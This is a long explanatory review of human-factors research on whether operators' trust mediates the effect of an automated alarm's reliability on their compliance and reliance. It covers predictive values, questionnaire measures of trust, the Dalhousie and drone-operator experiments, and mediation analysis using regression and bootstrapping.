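# Does trust carry the effect of an automated system's reliability on how operators respond?

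## Alarms, operators and the claim that trust links them

Human factors is the study of how people work with machines. In one common experiment, a person flies a simulated aircraft while an automated alarm monitors a second task. When the alarm signals, the person can stop flying to deal with the problem, finish the manoeuvre first, or ignore the signal. The alarm sometimes signals when nothing is wrong and sometimes stays silent when something is. In *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2015) ran this kind of experiment with 44 people to find out what makes operators respond to an alarm or ignore it. The alarms were right either 90% or 60% of the time.

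How operators respond to an alarm must depend partly on its record, since people treat an alarm that is usually right differently from one that is often wrong. But the record can affect what operators do only by changing something in the operators themselves, and the usual candidate is trust. On this account, errors lower trust, and lower trust makes operators slower or less willing to act on the alarm. Trust would then be what psychologists call a mediator, a variable through which a cause produces some or all of its effect. The account is plausible enough that for a long time few people tested it directly.

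*Trust in Automation*, a long review by Lee and See (2004), describes how the pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it crashed the aircraft. It also describes the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, then ran aground. By contrast, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Human-factors researchers call the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse. Whether designers should try to prevent these failures by working on trust depends on whether trust produces them.

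### Errors and responses

An alarm is the simplest signalling system, an automated device that tells an operator whether a critical event is present. The alarm either signals or stays silent, and the event is either present or absent, so there are four possible outcomes. A signal is a hit if the event is present and a false alarm if it is absent. Silence is a miss if the event is present and a correct rejection if it is absent. The hit rate is the share of events that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of occasions without an event on which the alarm goes off.

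Human-factors researchers mostly define an alarm's reliability as the share of all its outputs, including silences, that are correct. This measure leaves out whether the errors are mostly false alarms or misses, which an operator would want to know. Two alarms can each be right 60% of the time while one errs almost entirely through false alarms and the other almost entirely through misses. Chancey and colleagues varied this difference, called error bias, along with reliability, giving some participants an alarm prone to false alarms and others one prone to misses.

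Operators' responses also fall into two kinds, compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting as the alarm directs when it signals. Reliance means refraining from action while the alarm is silent or reports normal conditions. A pilot who checks the second task at every signal but also keeps checking it between signals complies fully but relies on the alarm little. Researchers have reason to separate the two because false alarms occur only when the alarm signals and misses only when it is silent. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (Chancey, 2016) describes a line of research that links each kind of error to its own psychological process and its own kind of trust.

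In much of the older literature, "reliance" means any use of automation, including switching on an autopilot. "Dependence" is the broader term in this report, and it covers compliance, reliance and following advice.

Experimenters commonly measure these behaviours by agreement rate and reaction time. The agreement rate is the share of the alarm's outputs with which the operator's response agrees. Reaction time is how long the operator takes to respond. An operator who answers every signal, but only after checking the raw readings, has perfect agreement but slow reaction times. A high agreement rate also does not necessarily mean that the operator is performing well, since agreeing with a false alarm counts as agreement.

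### What a signal is worth

The useful quantity for an operator who hears an alarm is its positive predictive value (PPV), the probability that a critical event is present when the system signals one. The operator does not need to know how many events the alarm catches. When the system is silent or reports normal conditions, the corresponding quantity is the negative predictive value (NPV), the probability that no critical event is present.

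Both follow from Bayes' theorem. Write p for the share of occasions on which an event occurs (the base rate), H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate. A signal can arise in two ways. Either an event occurs and the alarm catches it, which has probability H × p, or no event occurs and the alarm signals anyway, which has probability F × (1 − p). The PPV is the first of these as a share of the two together:

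PPV = H × p / [H × p + F × (1 − p)]

The same reasoning applied to silence gives:

NPV = (1 − F) × (1 − p) / [(1 − F) × (1 − p) + (1 − H) × p]

If an alarm has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.40, and events occur on 5% of occasions, its positive predictive value (PPV) is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.38), or about 0.10. If events occur on 80% of occasions, the same alarm's PPV is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.08), or about 0.89. Over 1,000 occasions, the expected counts are 40 correct and 380 false alarms in the first setting, and 640 correct and 80 false alarms in the second.

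| Per 1,000 occasions | Events on 5% | Events on 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 40 | 640 |
| Misses | 10 | 160 |
| False alarms | 380 | 80 |
| Correct rejections | 570 | 120 |
| Reliability | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| PPV | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| NPV | 0.98 | 0.43 |

The device is the same in both columns. A signal doubles the odds that an event is present, because H is twice F. In the first setting, an event is so unlikely beforehand that it remains unlikely after the odds double, and nine signals in ten are false. In the second, an event was already likely before the signal.

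As events go from rare to frequent, reliability rises only from 0.61 to 0.76, while the positive predictive value (PPV) rises about ninefold and the negative predictive value (NPV) falls by more than half. The error bias also reverses, from 38 false alarms for every miss to twice as many misses as false alarms. An operator who knows that an alarm is "60% reliable" but doesn't know the base rate therefore knows little about how they should respond to it.

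These probabilities also matter for the argument about trust, because an operator could in principle act on them alone. Suppose an operator wants only to be right as often as possible and treats missed events and needless responses as equally bad. If events occur on 5% of occasions, never acting is right 950 times in 1,000, compared with 610 for following the alarm. If they occur on 80% of occasions, always acting is right 800 times, compared with 760. The best response in each setting is therefore the same whether or not the alarm sounds. This can change when one mistake is worse than the other. At a PPV of 0.10, answering every signal is still worthwhile if ignoring a real event is more than nine and a half times as bad as a needless check, as it may well be in a cockpit.

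An operator who decides purely by calculation would respond differently to a better alarm without having any attitude towards it. An experiment showing that error rates change behaviour is therefore not, on its own, evidence about trust. The claim that trust mediates this effect goes beyond that finding, and what it adds depends on what trust is.

### Trust as an attitude

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve his or her goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be another person or an automated system, so long as it acts on the world on the person's behalf. A pilot faces uncertainty because he or she cannot tell, when a signal occurs, whether it is true. The pilot is vulnerable because he or she stands to lose something by leaving a true signal unanswered or by being distracted from flying by a false one. Lee and See hold that trust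 plays no role when a person does not depend on the system for anything that affects his or her goals.

This definition differs from others in calling trust an attitude. Other researchers had defined it as an expectation, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, or a behaviour. To distinguish these, Lee and See use a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. For example, a pilot who comes to believe that most signals are false might trust the alarm less, intend to leave the next signal until after the turn, and so answer it late.

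Each step can fail to lead to the next. Lee and See note that operators who trust the automation and intend to use it may not have time to engage it, or engaging it may take more effort than it saves. They also list workload, awareness of the situation and self-confidence as separate influences on the operator's behaviour. They place trust between beliefs about the automation and the intention to depend on it, so at least one more step comes before any behaviour an experimenter can time or count.

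Researchers have to ask people about an attitude of this kind, and usually do so with a rating scale. People may not know their own attitudes, or may give the answer they think sensible, but their ratings are a separate observation from the behaviour that the attitude is supposed to explain.

### How the claim grew

Lee and See trace the idea to the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who argued in 1975, and again with Robert Hennessy in 1984, that trust may mediate between people and automation just as it does between people. The 1984 statement came out of a two-day workshop in Sarasota, Florida, in February 1983, where nine experts discussed supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a computer, monitors it and steps in now and then, while the computer handles the moment-to-moment control.

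*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) has a section on trust that is barely two pages long. Its central point is that operators act on how trustworthy they think a system is, regardless of how trustworthy it actually is. An operator who distrusts a trustworthy system will spend time checking its lower-level functions, and past some point will prefer to do the job by hand. The section includes "Can I trust those warning indicators?" among the questions an operator might ask, so alarms were part of the subject from early on.

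Sheridan and Hennessy treated this as a question for research. They expected that a measure of an operator's trust would help to predict performance, and called for work towards a theory. They also reported a finding that does not fit the simple account well. Fairly inexperienced operators who were offered a computer algorithm for a task sometimes chose it even though readily available evidence showed that they could do the task better and faster themselves. Their one example of a measure of trust was whether the operator diagnoses situations as emergencies. An operator makes that judgement while responding, so it is not clearly either an attitude or a behaviour, and this ambiguity remained in the literature.

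Neville Moray of the University of Toronto was one of the nine at Sarasota and an author of much of the experimental work that followed. Muir applied models of trust between people to machines, then tested the result with Moray. Lee and Moray studied how trust changed in operators running a simulated pasteurisation plant, who could leave a controller on automatic or take over by hand. They also distinguished three bases of trust, which Lee and See later adopted: performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it).

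Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) summarise this tradition's findings in *Understanding Is Key*, a study of railway signallers. Operators' trust closely tracked the automation's reliability, and how competent they thought the automation was best predicted their overall trust. Small errors could badly damage trust even when they did not harm performance. Several studies found that people who trusted the automation more also used it more. Balfe and colleagues add that nearly all of these experiments took place in laboratories, and that it is an open question whether the results carry over to real workplaces.

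There are two reasons for caution about how far this supports the mediation claim for alarms. First, trust and use would be correlated if trust produced use, but also if good performance raised each separately. The calculating operator described above could report high trust in a good alarm without ever consulting that feeling. Second, an operator can think over and reverse a decision to run a pump by hand, whereas answering an alarm in the middle of a turn may take a second or two and leave little time for trust to affect the response. Self-confidence also seemed to matter in the plant experiments, since operators with more confidence in their own control than in the automation tended to work manually.

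Lee and See's 2004 review combined this research with work on trust from sociology, organisational studies and psychology. They write that trust guides dependence but does not completely determine it. Later work was often less cautious. Chancey (2013), in *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, the master's thesis that led to the flight-simulator paper, found several theoretical frameworks that treated trust as a "prime mediator" between a system's characteristics and people's use of it. These frameworks came closer to assuming what Sheridan had said only "may" be true.

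### Three positions on trust

Chancey and colleagues find three views in the literature, and the differences between them matter because data could disprove only two.

Some theorists treat trust as the main mediator, meaning that an alarm's errors affect operators' responses mostly by changing how much operators trust the alarm. If they are right, a change in the error rate should make little further difference to responses among operators with equal trust. One could also predict how operators will respond to a new alarm by asking how far they trust it, and training that corrects their trust should also correct their behaviour.

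Lee and See take a more modest view, in which trust is one influence among several. Errors may alter trust, and trust may alter responses, while workload, self-confidence or a plain estimate of the odds accounts for the rest of the effect. Trust can therefore carry a large share of the effect in one situation and almost none in another. Without numbers, this view is nearly impossible to refute, because any result short of complete mediation fits it. It becomes informative once someone specifies how large trust's share is, for which response, and under what conditions.

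The remaining view identifies trust with behaviour, so that trusting an alarm means answering it. Lee and See name Deutsch and Meyer among those who define trust as a behavioural result or a state of vulnerability. Sheridan later came close to this view. In *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* (2019), he defines trust as a propensity to accept vulnerability and use the automation nevertheless, and allows either a stated intention to use it or the physical act of using it to serve as the measure. His older list of seven attributes of trust, which he repeats there, includes the user's dependence on the automation.

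There is a case for defining trust as behaviour. Behaviour causes or prevents accidents, and an experimenter can record it continuously without stopping the task for a questionnaire. Recording it also doesn't rely on people's insight into their own minds. A researcher who only wants to know how error rates change compliance can call compliance "trust" without any loss.

Someone who uses "trust" as the name for an operator's response to an alarm cannot ask whether trust explains that response. Under this definition, "operators ignored the alarm because they did not trust it" means that they ignored it because they ignored it. Mediation means that a cause changes an outcome by changing a mediator. To test a claim of mediation, it must be possible to observe the outcome changing while the mediator stays the same. That is impossible here because every change in the response is by definition a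 change in trust, so the two correlate perfectly before anyone has collected any data.

The behavioural definition also groups together cases that an investigator would want to separate. One pilot might think well of an alarm but ignore a signal seconds before touchdown, while another ignores the same signal after a long run of false ones. Because they behave the same way, the behavioural definition counts them as equally trusting, yet a better alarm might help the second pilot and would do nothing for the first. A pilot may also regard an alarm as nearly worthless and still answer every signal because the event it warns of is a fire. Lee and See warn that treating trust as an intention or a behaviour risks confusing its effect with those of workload, situation awareness and self-confidence. Chancey, after running the flight-simulator experiment, also advised caution about defining trust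 as a type of behaviour.

The disagreement that experiments can address is therefore whether trust is the main mediator or one influence among several, which depends on how much of reliability's effect on responses trust carries. To make progress on it, a researcher has to measure trust separately from the response, in practice by asking operators to rate their trust and recording whether, and how fast, they answer the alarm.

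## From error rates to perceived reliability and trust

When an experimenter sets an aid to be right 70% of the time, the person using it usually doesn't know that figure. The user sees one output after another, notices that some are wrong, and forms an impression of how often the system is right, which researchers call perceived reliability. Errors therefore have to change perceived reliability before they can change trust. A person might misjudge the error rate, or might judge it well and still trust the system as much as before.

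### What people can infer from errors

Even an operator who kept a perfect tally would need many trials to estimate an aid's reliability. If an aid is right on 70% of trials, the standard error of its tally over 40 trials is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40), or about 0.07. About 19 times in 20, the tally would fall between 55% and 85%, and an aid that is right 80% of the time could easily produce the same result. After ten trials, the range is so wide that the tally is nearly useless.

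Keeping a tally also requires knowing which outputs were wrong. A pilot who checks the second task after a signal finds out, but in some tasks nobody reveals the right answer, and people can only compare the aid's judgement with their own. Suppose that a task has two possible answers, that the person is right with probability a and the aid with probability r, and that their errors are independent. Their answers match when both are right or both are wrong:

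probability of a match = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

A person who is right 70% of the time will agree with a coin toss on 50% of trials and with a perfect aid on 70%, a difference of only 20 points between a useless aid and a perfect one. Someone who assumed their own answers were always correct would conclude that the perfect aid was 70% reliable.

People often underestimate the reliability of an imperfect aid, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), an article on how reliability and task difficulty affect aided decisions. It suggests that they do so because they expect automation to be flawless, which researchers call the "perfect automation" schema. As the calculation above suggests, people may also count some of their own mistakes against the aid, at least when they get no feedback.

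How much an error reveals about an aid's reliability also depends on the difficulty of the task. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, cite work by Madhavan and Wiegmann suggesting that people lose trust when an aid gets an easy target wrong. This loss of trust is reasonable, since an aid that fails on easy cases will probably fail on hard ones too. People can therefore trust one aid more than another even when both have the same error rate.

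Whether a system's errors are false alarms or misses may affect trust less than one would expect. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System* (2021) varied a system's false-alarm rate while holding its overall reliability constant. The hypothesis was that people would have less trust in the system with more false alarms, because a false alarm is easier to notice than a miss, but trust did not differ between the two systems.

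### How trust moves after one success or failure

Most experiments measure trust once, at the end. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) asked 75 people to rate their trust in a computer aid after every trial. Each participant studied 150 pictures and then, on each of 40 trials, tried to pick which of two images they had seen before. They chose an image, saw the aid's recommendation, chose again and learned whether their final answer was correct. They then rated their trust by marking a line, and the researchers converted the mark to a score from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

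| Person's first answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Mean change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

The two remaining combinations occurred too rarely to analyse.

Trust rose after correct recommendations and fell after wrong ones. When the person's own answers were the same, a failure lowered trust about three times as much as a success raised it. Earlier experiments had found the same asymmetry. In Lee and Moray's simulated plant, for instance, trust climbed slowly but dropped sharply when a pump failed. But that pump failed on only two trials, so surprise might have caused the drop. The group with the aid that was 70% reliable saw 12 failures in 40 trials, and Yang and colleagues conclude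 that the asymmetry persists when failures are common.

Trust ratings also changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the aid's advice. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the final answer was also wrong, an example of outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result. A right recommendation raised trust more when the person's first answer was wrong. There was weaker evidence that a wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the person's first answer was right (p = 0.07). Two people using the same aid can therefore come to trust it differently because one has a better memory for pictures.

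Trust fell most, by 5 points, when people gave up a correct answer for the aid's wrong one. In those trials, people followed the advice first and lost trust afterwards, whereas the mediation claim says that trust changes first and then affects the response. When an experimenter measures trust therefore matters.

The size of each change did not depend significantly on which aid people had, yet the groups' mean ratings ended far apart, at 56.6, 73.8 and 81.6. Yang and colleagues infer that reliability affects trust by accumulation, since a less reliable aid fails more often and each failure lowers trust. A rough check supports this. If each success adds 1.2 points and each failure subtracts 3.7, the 90% group should have ended about 38 points above the 70% group. The actual gap was 25, which is smaller but of the right order, and we would expect some levelling off on a scale that stops at 100.

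The aid's reliability mattered considerably more to trust than people's trust propensity, their general tendency to trust machines, which they rated before they began. In a regression on the ratings after the last trial, each extra percentage point of reliability was associated with 1.32 more points of trust, and each extra point of propensity with 0.45 more. Ten points of reliability therefore predicted about the same difference in trust as 29 points of propensity, while typical differences in propensity within a group were only 10 to 15 points.

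Yang and other co-workers have also modelled trust as a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent a belief about a proportion. In a simple version of such a model, a person counts successes and failures but gives each failure k times the weight of a success. With long experience, expected trust then settles near:

r / (r + k × (1 − r))

If k is 1, trust equals reliability. If k is 3, trust is 0.44 for an aid that is right 70% of the time, 0.57 at 80%, and 0.75 at 90%. Giving failures extra weight lowers trust below reliability and makes the relationship curved, so a ten-point gain in reliability raises trust more near the top of the range. In an alarm experiment in Berlin, trust ratings were not a linear function of reliability, but many other models would also predict some kind of curve.

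### When reliability changes during the task

"Trust tracks reliability" can mean that people with more reliable aids report more trust, as Yang and colleagues found. It can also mean that a person's trust rises and falls as the aid gets better or worse. A laboratory at Dalhousie University has tested this second claim three times and found little support for it.

In *Trust with Increasing and Decreasing Reliability* (2024), Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had 98 people judge which of two colours dominated an image, while an automated aid recommended an answer. Over 300 trials, the aid improved from 50% to 100% reliable for one group and declined from 100% to 50% for the other. Trust fell in both groups, even though one group's aid was improving. In a further experiment, the aid improved from 70% to 100%, and trust rose.

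An aid that is right half the time on a two-choice task is no better than a coin toss, so people who started with one had good reason to think it worthless. Dalhousie University's *Most People Don't Trust Automation and It Gets Worse the More They Work With It*, an account of the study for general readers, suggests that such people soon stop checking the aid. The researchers gave them no feedback on their answers, so they might never have found out that the aid was improving.

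The matching formula could also explain part of the decline in trust, but an early decision to ignore the aid fits both groups' results better. Under the formula, people who are right 70% of the time and assume they are always right would see even a perfect aid "fail" on three trials in ten. If each apparent failure lowered trust three times as much as a success raised it, trust would keep falling to the end. But the same would apply to the group that started at 70%, where trust rose, so the formula cannot be the full explanation.

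The laboratory's next experiment measured dependence as well as trust. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had people answer before and after seeing the aid's recommendation. They measured dependence by how often people switched when the aid disagreed with their first answer. They recruited 139 people online and analysed 80, after dropping those whose first answers were little better than chance. Reliability again varied between 50% and 100%, in six blocks of 50 trials, and people rated their trust every ten trials.

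Trust stayed level in both groups, but dependence rose a little with the improving aid and fell a little with the declining one. Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence can change without a change in trust. The evidence that dependence changed is modest. The two trends differed clearly from each other, but each was only about two or three percentage points per block, and neither was significant alone.

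Accuracy is a poor guide to dependence. Someone who defers to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements will be right more often when the aid is better, without depending on it any more than before. This weakens their seemingly stronger results for accuracy, in which people's final answers improved and worsened along with the aid. It also affects the 2024 study by Rittenberg and colleagues, whose only evidence on dependence was accuracy.

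Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation*, then supplied the missing feedback by telling 80 people the correct answer after every trial. Contrary to their expectation, trust did not follow the aid's reliability. People who began with a perfect aid trusted it more than people who began with one that was right half the time, and neither group's trust changed across blocks.

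Both groups worked through the same six levels of reliability in opposite orders, so each used an aid that was right on 75% of trials overall. The group whose aid declined to chance finished with higher trust ratings than the group whose aid improved. If people had weighed all 300 trials equally, the two groups would have finished with the same trust, and if they had gone by recent trials, the group with the improving aid would have finished with more. First impressions therefore seem to have outweighed later experience, although the statistics call for some care. The test of the difference between groups has 452 degrees of freedom, where 80 people would normally give 78, which suggests that the analysis counted each person several times.

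These three studies used very similar tasks but got different results. Trust fell in both groups in the first study. It stayed level in the second and third, but only in the third did it differ between the groups. The studies differed in more than feedback, so it is hard to say what caused the disagreement. However, trust did not rise in any of them when the aid went from chance to perfect performance.

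Trust therefore follows reliability fairly well when different people use aids of different but constant quality and learn the outcome of each trial, but poorly when an aid's reliability changes after its user has formed an opinion of it. An airline that repaired a bad alarm could not assume that its pilots would come to trust it. If reliability changes and trust doesn't, trust cannot mediate the effect of that change on behaviour.

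### Trained operators in a realistic simulator

Students and online workers judging pictures have little at stake and no professional experience with the system. Wilson and colleagues, at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, tried to vary trust among 22 soldiers who were professional drone operators. Each flew a one-hour mission in the Army's simulator, looking for a high-value target in a crowded civilian area. As a secondary task, they tested a system that announced armoured vehicles by confirming or denying each announcement. The announcements were correct 90% of the time for half the operators and 70% for the rest, and all the errors were false alarms.

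The two groups did not differ in their scores on either trust questionnaire they filled in afterwards. Wilson and colleagues had expected an effect of a full standard deviation and found one less than a fifth that size.

Some other measures did differ between the groups. Operators with the better system agreed more strongly that it analysed problems consistently, so they had apparently noticed its quality. They were also more willing to say that they believed the system rather than themselves when uncertain. In an analysis that took fatigue into account, operators trusted the better system more, and the difference was largest among the most tired. These results are compatible with the idea that errors changed perceived reliability without changing overall trust very much.

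The study is weak evidence for anything stronger. The pandemic stopped recruitment before it reached the planned 34 people, and with 11 in each group the study had only about a 60% chance of detecting the large effect its planners hoped for. The differences on single questions come from one-tailed tests, which reach significance more easily. The fatigue analysis divides 22 people among six combinations of accuracy and tiredness, an average of fewer than four people in each. The study also reports a t value of 3.0 with a p value of 0.77 for one questionnaire, which cannot both be right (a t of 0.30 would fit).

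The null result shows that raising an aid's reliability from 70% to 90% does not guarantee a visible change on a standard trust questionnaire, even though both figures fall within the range that Yang and colleagues used successfully. It does not show that experienced operators' trust is unaffected by errors. The questionnaires may be one reason for the null result.

### What the questionnaires ask

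Lee and See's three bases of trust (performance, process and purpose) are one way to sort the questions. A user trusts an alarm for its performance when they have seen it get things right, for its process when they understand its method and find it suited to the situation, and for its purpose when the designers' intentions fit what the user wants. Kohn and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, treat these bases as machine versions of three qualities that people look for in one another: ability, integrity and benevolence.

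Trust can be high on one basis and low on another. A pilot may know that an alarm is often wrong and still believe that its makers set it to err on the side of safety. That pilot has low trust in the alarm's performance and high trust in its purpose. Experiments that vary the error rate act mainly on trust in performance. They give people no reason to change their trust on the other two bases unless people draw conclusions about the method or the designers.

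Kohn and colleagues found that the questionnaire researchers most often cite by name is a 12-item checklist published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000. Five items express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive or behaves in an underhanded manner. Of the other seven, six are favourable and cover confidence, security, integrity, dependability, reliability and trust, and the seventh is about the person's familiarity with the system. Researchers either reverse the scores on the distrust items and average all 12, or report trust and distrust separately.

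The items did not come from the three bases. Reviewers for a database of rating scales at George Mason University (2025) note that Jian and colleagues tested single words during development, whereas the finished scale consists of statements, and that they did not report how they turned the words into statements. The reviewers also say it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements as items.

Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire, also from 2000, has 25 items, five on each of these topics: how understandable the system seems, how technically competent it seems, how reliable it seems, how attached the person is to it, and how much faith they have in it. For an alarm experiment published in 2017, Chancey and his colleagues adapted this questionnaire to measure performance, process and purpose. The resulting Chancey scale is based on Lee and See's theory, whereas the Jian checklist is based on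 words that people associate with trust.

Many researchers use neither. Kohn and colleagues report that the most common method is a scale the experimenters made up, often a single question about how much the person trusts the system. A single question is quick enough to repeat on every trial, as Yang and colleagues did, but each person has to decide what "trust" means. In a meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, Razin (2023) describes a growing number of competing constructs and very uneven validation.

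### Comparing trust across studies

Yang and colleagues' experiment shows how much the choice of trust measure matters, because the same people completed three of them. They gave the single rating after the last trial and filled in the Jian checklist and an eight-item questionnaire by Muir and Moray, which is mostly about how well and how predictably the aid does its job.

| Aid's reliability | Single rating | Jian checklist | Muir and Moray |
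|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 64.9 | 72.1 |

Between the worst and best aids, the single rating rises by 25 points, Muir and Moray's questionnaire by about 19 and the Jian checklist by about 14. The regression weights for reliability follow the same order, at 1.32, 1.00 and 0.77. The single rating rises mostly between 70% and 80% reliability, while the two questionnaires rise mostly between 80% and 90%. Each group had about 25 people, so the scores at 80% may be imprecise, but a researcher who used only one of these measures would have reported a different relationship between reliability and trust depending on which one they chose.

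The content of the items probably explains part of this. Wrong recommendations about pictures give people little reason to call an aid underhanded or to feel less familiar with it, so including items like these makes the average score change less. The Jian checklist was also one of the two questionnaires on which the drone operators' scores did not differ.

Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) compared the Jian and Chancey scales in *Multilevel Confirmatory Factor Analysis Reveals Two Distinct Human–Automation Trust Constructs*, using data from 129 people in four experiments. Factor analysis identifies groups of items whose scores rise and fall together, and assumes that each group reflects one underlying attitude. The multilevel version separates differences between people from changes in one person's ratings over time. The two scales were only weakly related, although both are meant to measure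 trust in automation. Within the Jian scale, trust and distrust formed separate factors.

*Psychometric properties of the Chinese version of the trust between People and Automation Scale* tested a translation of the checklist on samples of 310 and 508 adults, and also found that two factors, trust and distrust, fitted best. If these are different attitudes, averaging the 12 items mixes them, and a person can be wary of an alarm while also thinking it dependable. But the two factors could also result from the wording, since all five distrust items are negative statements, the other seven items are positive, and people may answer negative statements differently. Factor analysis of this checklist alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, because no item expresses trust in negative words.

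The weak relation between the scales is the more serious problem for interpreting the mediation experiments. Suppose one team uses the Chancey scale and finds that trust carries part of the effect of errors, while another uses the Jian checklist and finds that it carries none. Both findings could be correct, because the teams may have measured different attitudes. In that case, neither result would be a good test of whether the other replicates. Comparisons are safer between studies that use the same scale or report scores for performance, process and purpose separately.

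Choosing the scale that responds most strongly to reliability would not solve this. A scale can respond strongly because its items are, in effect, questions about how reliable the system is. The Jian checklist includes the statement that the aid is reliable, and Muir and Moray ask whether it performs its function properly. A person could answer either item from the tally alone, and the answer would be a belief rather than the attitude that Lee and See call trust. Kohn and colleagues advise against using questions about competence as the only measure of trust for much the same reason.

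Experimenters can best separate trust from perceived reliability by asking people both how often they think the system is right and how much they trust it. If they ask only about trust, an apparent effect of trust on responses may be an effect of perceived reliability. Noise in the trust scale can cause the opposite error, leading experimenters to underestimate how much of reliability's effect on responses occurs through trust.

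## How mediation is tested, with one alarm experiment worked through

Suppose one group of operators uses an alarm that is right 60% of the time and another group uses one that is right 90% of the time. The operators rate their trust in their alarm from 0 to 100, and an experimenter then records how often they agree with it. Suppose also that agreement is 20 percentage points higher in the group with the better alarm. Mediation analysis divides those 20 points into a part that passes through trust and a part that doesn't.

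### The three regressions

MacKinnon, Fairchild and Fritz (2007), in *Mediation Analysis*, call the cause X, the mediator M and the outcome Y. In this example X is 0 for the worse alarm and 1 for the better one, M is the trust rating and Y is the agreement rate. The analysis uses three regression equations:

Y = i₁ + cX + e₁

M = i₂ + aX + e₂

Y = i₃ + c′X + bM + e₃

Each i is a constant, and each e is the part of a person's score that the equation doesn't explain. The coefficient c is the total effect of the alarm's quality on agreement, here 20 points, and a is the effect of the alarm's quality on trust. In the third equation, b is the difference in agreement for each point of difference in trust among operators who had the same alarm. The direct effect, c′, is the difference in agreement between operators who had different alarms but trusted them equally.

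The indirect effect is the product ab. If trust is 10 points higher with the better alarm, and each extra point of trust goes with half a point more agreement among operators with the same alarm, then ab is 10 × 0.5, or 5 points. The direct effect is the remaining 15, because in ordinary linear regression

c = c′ + ab

This sum may not hold when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a pilot answered a particular signal, because researchers then use other kinds of regression.

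An alarm's record can have a large effect on trust and still have no indirect effect on how people respond, because ab is zero whenever b is zero. Evidence that errors lower trust therefore supports only the first half of the mediation claim. The equations also use the same b for every alarm. If trust matters for a mediocre alarm but not for an excellent one, a single b won't accurately describe the effect of trust for either. Researchers can check whether b differs between alarms by adding the product of X and M to the third equation.

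### Deciding whether there is an indirect effect

The most widely used procedure comes from a 1986 paper by the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny, and has four steps. The researcher first shows that X predicts Y, so that there is an effect to explain, and then that X predicts M. The third step is to show that M predicts Y with X held constant, and the fourth is to show that the effect of X on Y is smaller when M is in the equation. In the notation above, c, a and b must each differ significantly from zero, and c′ must be smaller than c.

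Requiring a significant total effect can lead researchers to miss mediation. One reason is that two processes can cancel out. In a hypothetical example from MacKinnon and colleagues, more intelligent factory workers produce more because they are able and less because they get bored, so intelligence has no overall relation to output even though boredom mediates part of its effect. Even without cancellation, as *Power Anomalies in Testing Mediation* points out, a study can be much less likely to detect a total effect than an indirect effect of the same size. With 100 people, two standardised paths of 0.4 (measured in standard deviations) and no direct effect, a study would detect the indirect effect about 96 times in 100 and the total effect about 36 times.

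An alternative is to test the product ab itself. The usual formula for its standard error, due to Michael Sobel, is

SE(ab) = √(a² × SE(b)² + b² × SE(a)²)

Researchers divide ab by this standard error and compare the resulting test statistic with a normal distribution. But the product of two estimates usually has a skewed distribution, so intervals calculated this way tend to be too low when the indirect effect is positive, and the test misses real effects.

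Bootstrapping does not assume that estimates of ab are normally distributed. A computer draws people at random from the original sample, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new sample of the same size. It recalculates ab, then repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form an interval for the indirect effect, and this interval need not be symmetrical. If the interval excludes zero, the researcher concludes that there is an indirect effect.

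Researchers often call mediation full or partial. It is full if c′ is zero, meaning that the alarm's record makes no further difference once trust is held constant, and partial if both ab and c′ differ from zero. In practice, many researchers claim full mediation when c′ isn't statistically significant. This makes full mediation easier to claim from a small sample, because a small enough study will fail to detect almost any direct effect.

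The proportion mediated, ab/c, is more relevant to the dispute about trust. It should be near 1 if trust is the main mediator, and could take almost any value if trust is one influence among several. In the invented example it is 5/20, or 25%. It can be negative or greater than 1 when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that it is unstable in samples of fewer than 500 people, and alarm experiments rarely have as many as 100.

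### When each person uses both alarms

Many alarm experiments have every operator use both a more reliable and a less reliable alarm. In the 2017 experiment by Chancey and his colleagues, reported in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, each of 88 people used one system that was right 90% of the time and another that was right 60% of the time.

The analysis then works on differences within each person. For every operator, the researcher subtracts the trust rating for the worse alarm from the rating for the better one, and does the same with agreement. The average difference in trust is a, and the average difference in agreement is c. To find b, the researcher asks whether the operators whose trust changed most were also those whose agreement changed most. (The full version of this regression also includes each operator's average trust.)

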